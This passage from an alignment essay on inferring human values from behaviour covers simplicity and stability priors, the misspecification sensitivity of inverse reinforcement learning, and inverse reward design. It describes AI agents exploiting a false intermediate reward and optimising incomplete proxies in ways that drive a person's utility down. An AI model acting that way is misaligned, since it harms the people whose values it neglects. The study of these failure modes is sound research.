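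The same design could test values. An observer would infer one utility for each outcome from forced choices, then predict the model's ratings, its advice to users and how it spends a budget. The observer could use the marginal likelihood to compare a single set of utilities with a separate set for each context. Values are a harder case than beliefs, because evidence about a patient pulls all of a model's answers towards the same conclusion, and nothing comparable does this for its answers about the worth of an elephant. Actions also depend on beliefs, so the prompts would have to state each action's consequences, and the observer would have to check that the model accepted them. Smolin and Wilder's method could help with that check. The experiment should also include a model with a value researchers have trained into it, like the Llama model with a chosen attitude to risk. If the observer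 couldn't predict that model's behaviour in a new format, failing to predict other models' behaviour would not show that they lack stable values.

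## How the prior changes conclusions and the actions based on them

Kokotajlo offered two explanations for the behaviour of a man who gives small sums to famous charities, usually at public events, and never checks whether the money does any good. One is that the man cares about the poor, but is stingy, likes an audience and is bad at choosing charities. The other is that he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. A simplicity prior favours the second explanation because the first needs a separate assumption for each oddity.

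Suppose the excuses take ten extra bits to describe. The observer then starts at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the cynical explanation. More public gifts won't change those odds, because both explanations predict them equally well, but anonymous gifts would. If a man who cares takes 30% of his chances to give anonymously, and a man who wants to look caring takes 3%, each anonymous gift divides the odds by ten, so three would make the two explanations about equally likely. Each chance the man being observed passes up multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

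Kokotajlo didn't regard the example as a failure of Occam's razor, since the cynical explanation may be true. But the man may also want both things, and a prior for few values counts against that. Such priors can also delete minor values, as when the Laplace prior reduced the shopper's 30p for taste to zero. (Kosoy's formula has a related weakness, since it can favour a crude goal over a refined one.)

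A stability prior can lead an observer to keep attributing values to people who no longer hold them, especially when the observer stops collecting evidence. Suppose a delivery company is 99% sure that a shopper cares about hens and starts ordering free-range eggs for her, so it no longer sees her choose. If its model assumes that values never change, it will still be 99% sure a year later. If the model allows a 1% chance of a switch each week, its confidence falls to 67% over the year, which is a good reason to ask her.

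People also change their behaviour because they learn. A newcomer to a city may try five cafés before settling on one, even though her taste in cafés stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling human error assume a policy fixed over time. An observer using such a method would pool her early experiments with her later routine and infer weaker preferences than she has.

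Assuming that people share values makes unusual people seem more like the group than they are. The Bayesian observer in Stanley and colleagues' study starts by treating each new person as a random draw from the population. When partial pooling gives equal weight to the group and to a person's own data, it halves the average squared error compared with using only that person's data. But it increases the expected error for anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the group mean, which is 8% of people if values follow a Gaussian distribution. The delivery company would serve most customers better but make larger mistakes about those who care most and least about hens. Pooling data from one person's different situations has the same drawback on unusual occasions. It might lead an assistant to suggest a cheap present to a woman who is careful with money except on her daughter's birthday.

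### When leaving out a value matters

The cost of such errors depends on what someone does with the estimate. Suppose a helper divides one unit of money between two goods, spending x on the first and y on the second, for a person whose true value is

0.9√x + 0.1√y, with x + y = 1

The best split spends 1.2% on the second good and has a value of 0.906. A helper whose model leaves out that good spends everything on the first and gets 0.900, a loss of about 0.6%. With logarithms instead of square roots, the best split spends 10% on the second good, and there is no limit to the loss from neglecting it:

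| Share spent on the second good | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Best share | 0.906 | −0.33 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.905 | −0.47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.901 | −0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.900 | −1.38 |
| None | 0.900 | Minus infinity |

Square roots suit a good that the person likes but can do without, such as jam, while logarithms suit one she can't do without, such as water. The weight is 0.1 in both cases, so a value with a small weight isn't necessarily safe to ignore.

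A person choosing for herself would spend far more on the second good in the logarithmic case, so her behaviour gives some warning. But it gives no warning if the good has always been free. For example, a shopping record contains no purchases of air, so a simple model fitted to it would assign air no value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when omissions have unlimited costs. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level, or below it, under two conditions:

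- For every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of utility.

The logarithmic example meets both conditions if we treat ln x and ln y as the attributes, since neither has a lower limit. The square-root example doesn't, because √y can't fall below zero.

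A loss can also be large but limited. In another of their examples, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If amounts can't go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

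Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, improving a suitable proxy also improves the person's utility. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on whichever attributes currently matter most. This works for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to react. But the first remedy requires the robot to know which attributes to leave unchanged, and the second requires the person to know and state her own values. An observer who has inferred a short list of values from behaviour may not know enough to apply either remedy.

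Adding a value that the person doesn't have can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that has to spend a long time in an ordinary state each time it reaches its real goal. If the inferred reward function also gives a small reward for a step towards that goal, the agent can get more reward on average by staying at that step forever. An assistant that thought Miriam enjoyed flu vaccinations for their own sake might keep booking them. A simplicity prior helps if it removes the false reward.

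### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

Assumptions other than the prior can also mislead an observer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the observer's model of the agent is slightly wrong. On the paper's scale, 0 means two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. The table shows what the paper can guarantee without restricting the possible reward functions.

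| What the observer gets wrong | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The softmax setting β | The ranking of policies is correct |
| The discount factor, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
| The agent's policy, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 1 |

A wrong β is harmless if the observer lets all the rewards change together, because it then only rescales them. In the egg example, the weight on price is fixed, so a wrong β distorts the value inferred for hen welfare.

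A small error in the discount factor can lead an assistant to act wrongly. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. She doesn't care which, so she stops half the time. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the observer thinks it is 0.90. The observer could explain her behaviour with a reward of 90 for reaching the shop and −100 for the drive home from it, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. An assistant that used these rewards with the correct discount factor would value the stop at 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1 and send her to the shop every time. Rewards ten times as large would explain her behaviour equally well, but the assistant would then overvalue the stop by 10 instead of 1.

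Similarly, an observer who is wrong about transition probabilities may infer the wrong rewards. For example, a lottery with a reward of 99 for winning and −1 for losing has an average reward of zero if the chance of winning is 1%, but an average of 1 if the chance is 2%. The agent's own beliefs about the chances may also be unknown, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can predict in that case.

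A small error in the policy can reverse the inferred values, because very weak preferences and their exact opposites both produce nearly random choices. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, since large rewards can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of badly mismatched reward functions is enough to remove the guarantee. The driver example needs rewards of 90 and −100 to produce an error of 1, and a prior for small rewards would make that explanation unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results. If the true reward function is probably simple, and the model is robust when restricted to simple ones, a simplicity prior would make a large error unlikely. This is a better argument for simplicity than the claim that simplicity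 alone can separate values from mistakes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic. It also finds that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards, but its example changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Under stronger assumptions, the paper proves that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most 2/c times the error in the model, where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. In tests on simple grids and a lunar-landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

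Their bound can be very loose. In the egg example, if values can be as high as £8, c is about 0.001, because a shopper with a value that high buys free-range eggs almost every time, and small changes in her value hardly affect her choices. Suppose the model predicts that a shopper buys free-range eggs 71% of the time when the true figure is 73%. The bound allows an error of about £1.50 in her value for welfare, but the actual error would be about 10p. The proof also assumes that the data single out one reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false.

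Reducing large errors in the model is still worthwhile, as Chan and colleagues' simulations of irrational agents showed. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the agent can see both will conclude that the larger reward isn't much better.

Later papers support both the optimism and the caution. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inferred rewards lead to results about as good as the agent's own if a reward function close to the true one explains the agent's behaviour in every environment considered. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal but not the dieter, because no single set of weights on pleasure and harm would make a patient man order fruit a day ahead and take cake at the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning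 with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that a wrong model of decisions can still yield a well-defined reward function that isn't the agent's own, so a precise estimate doesn't prove that the model is right.

### Acting on more than one explanation

Keeping the whole posterior can prevent the worst errors. In the logarithmic example, suppose the helper assigns 95% probability to the person caring only about the first good and 5% to the true values. The plan with the highest expected value spends 0.5% on the second good, which leaves the person 0.21 short of the best possible value. Even if the true values have a probability of only one in a million, the shortfall is 1.3 rather than unlimited.

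Averaging doesn't always lead to caution, though. If rewards are weighted sums of features, maximising the average reward is the same as maximising the reward given by the average weights. A robot that assigns equal probability to a new kind of terrain being good or bad will therefore treat it as neutral and drive over it.

The observer can also repeat the analysis under several priors. In the donor example, one anonymous gift cuts the odds in favour of the cynical explanation tenfold, so starting odds of 1,000 to 1 become 100 to 1, odds of 10 to 1 become even, and even odds become 1 to 10. A fundraiser can appeal to both motives by offering to put the donor's name on a wall and telling him which charities do the most good. If she can do only one, her choice depends on the prior, and she should look for more evidence before relying on it.

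Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, deal with unfamiliar terrain by planning for the worst plausible case. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. She forgets to mention lava because there is none on the training map. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into lava on a new map. Their robot instead treats the function as evidence about what she wants, and assumes that

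P(written reward function | true reward function) is proportional to exp(β × true reward from the resulting behaviour in training)

On a map without lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour, so Alice's reward function provides no evidence about that weight. The robot therefore keeps the uncertainty about lava that was in its prior. It draws several reward functions from its posterior and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. On test maps with 5% lava, this robot drove into lava much less often than the literal one. It also did so in a harder test with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into familiar types.

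Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Its choices also depend on which option has a reward of zero under every hypothesis. If that option is a familiar road, the robot takes a new road only when every hypothesis favours the new one. If it is the new road, the robot takes it unless every hypothesis favours the familiar one.

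Measuring regret removes this dependence, because only the differences between plans matter. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action whose loss, such as regret, is smallest in the worst case. They also report the size of that loss, since even the safest choice may be too risky. The host who doesn't know whether his guest wants cake can at best guarantee losing no more than 5 units over ten evenings. This method doesn't use probabilities, so a far-fetched reward function counts as much as a plausible one.

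The host can do better with a test whose result depends on which explanation is right. Offering the donor an easy way to give anonymously would be more informative than asking whether he cares about the poor, because he would say yes to that question under either explanation.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, designed a robot that chooses questions in this way. A person first shows it how to carry a cup of coffee, and the robot works out which features of the task the person neglected. It keeps what it learned about the other relevant features, resets the neglected ones to a flat prior, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights close to zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, picking the pairs it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

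In simulations, this prior improved the robot's average score by 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, the prior improved the results, and telling people which feature to focus on improved them further. But in simulations, focusing on a single feature when the person had neglected only one raised the score at first and then lowered it, because answers about the distance to a person gave no information about how to trade that distance off against the distance to a laptop. The robot also discards good evidence if it wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature.

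### Values that the prior leaves out

None of these remedies helps when the prior gives the true value structure zero probability, because no behaviour can then raise that probability. Suppose the donor gives only because he promised his dying mother he would, and he keeps the promise even when nobody is watching. An observer who allows only Kokotajlo's two explanations will become increasingly confident that the donor cares about the poor.

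Neither of the two listed explanations includes the promise, so the posterior doesn't either, whatever odds the observer gives them. Cautious planning relies on disagreement between hypotheses, so if they all leave out the same value, it gives the observer no reason to avoid damaging what the person values. Asking questions also doesn't help, because the observer picks them to separate the listed explanations and then has to fit every answer to one of them.

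All the methods in this section have some version of this limit. Merker and colleagues assume a list of possible features, and Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward function is in the set they keep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method needs a prior that gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward function. If their robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts probably couldn't represent what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method but still needs a prior over true reward functions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for a learner that can't copy the expert exactly, but still assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known class.

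An observer can reserve some probability for "something else", but that hypothesis doesn't predict specific behaviour or identify what to protect. It can still justify leaving unfamiliar things alone and checking how well the best model predicts new choices. Poor predictions suggest that the model is missing something, but good predictions are weaker evidence that it is complete, because another value in the model may explain the same choices, as when altruism looks like a dislike of inequality.
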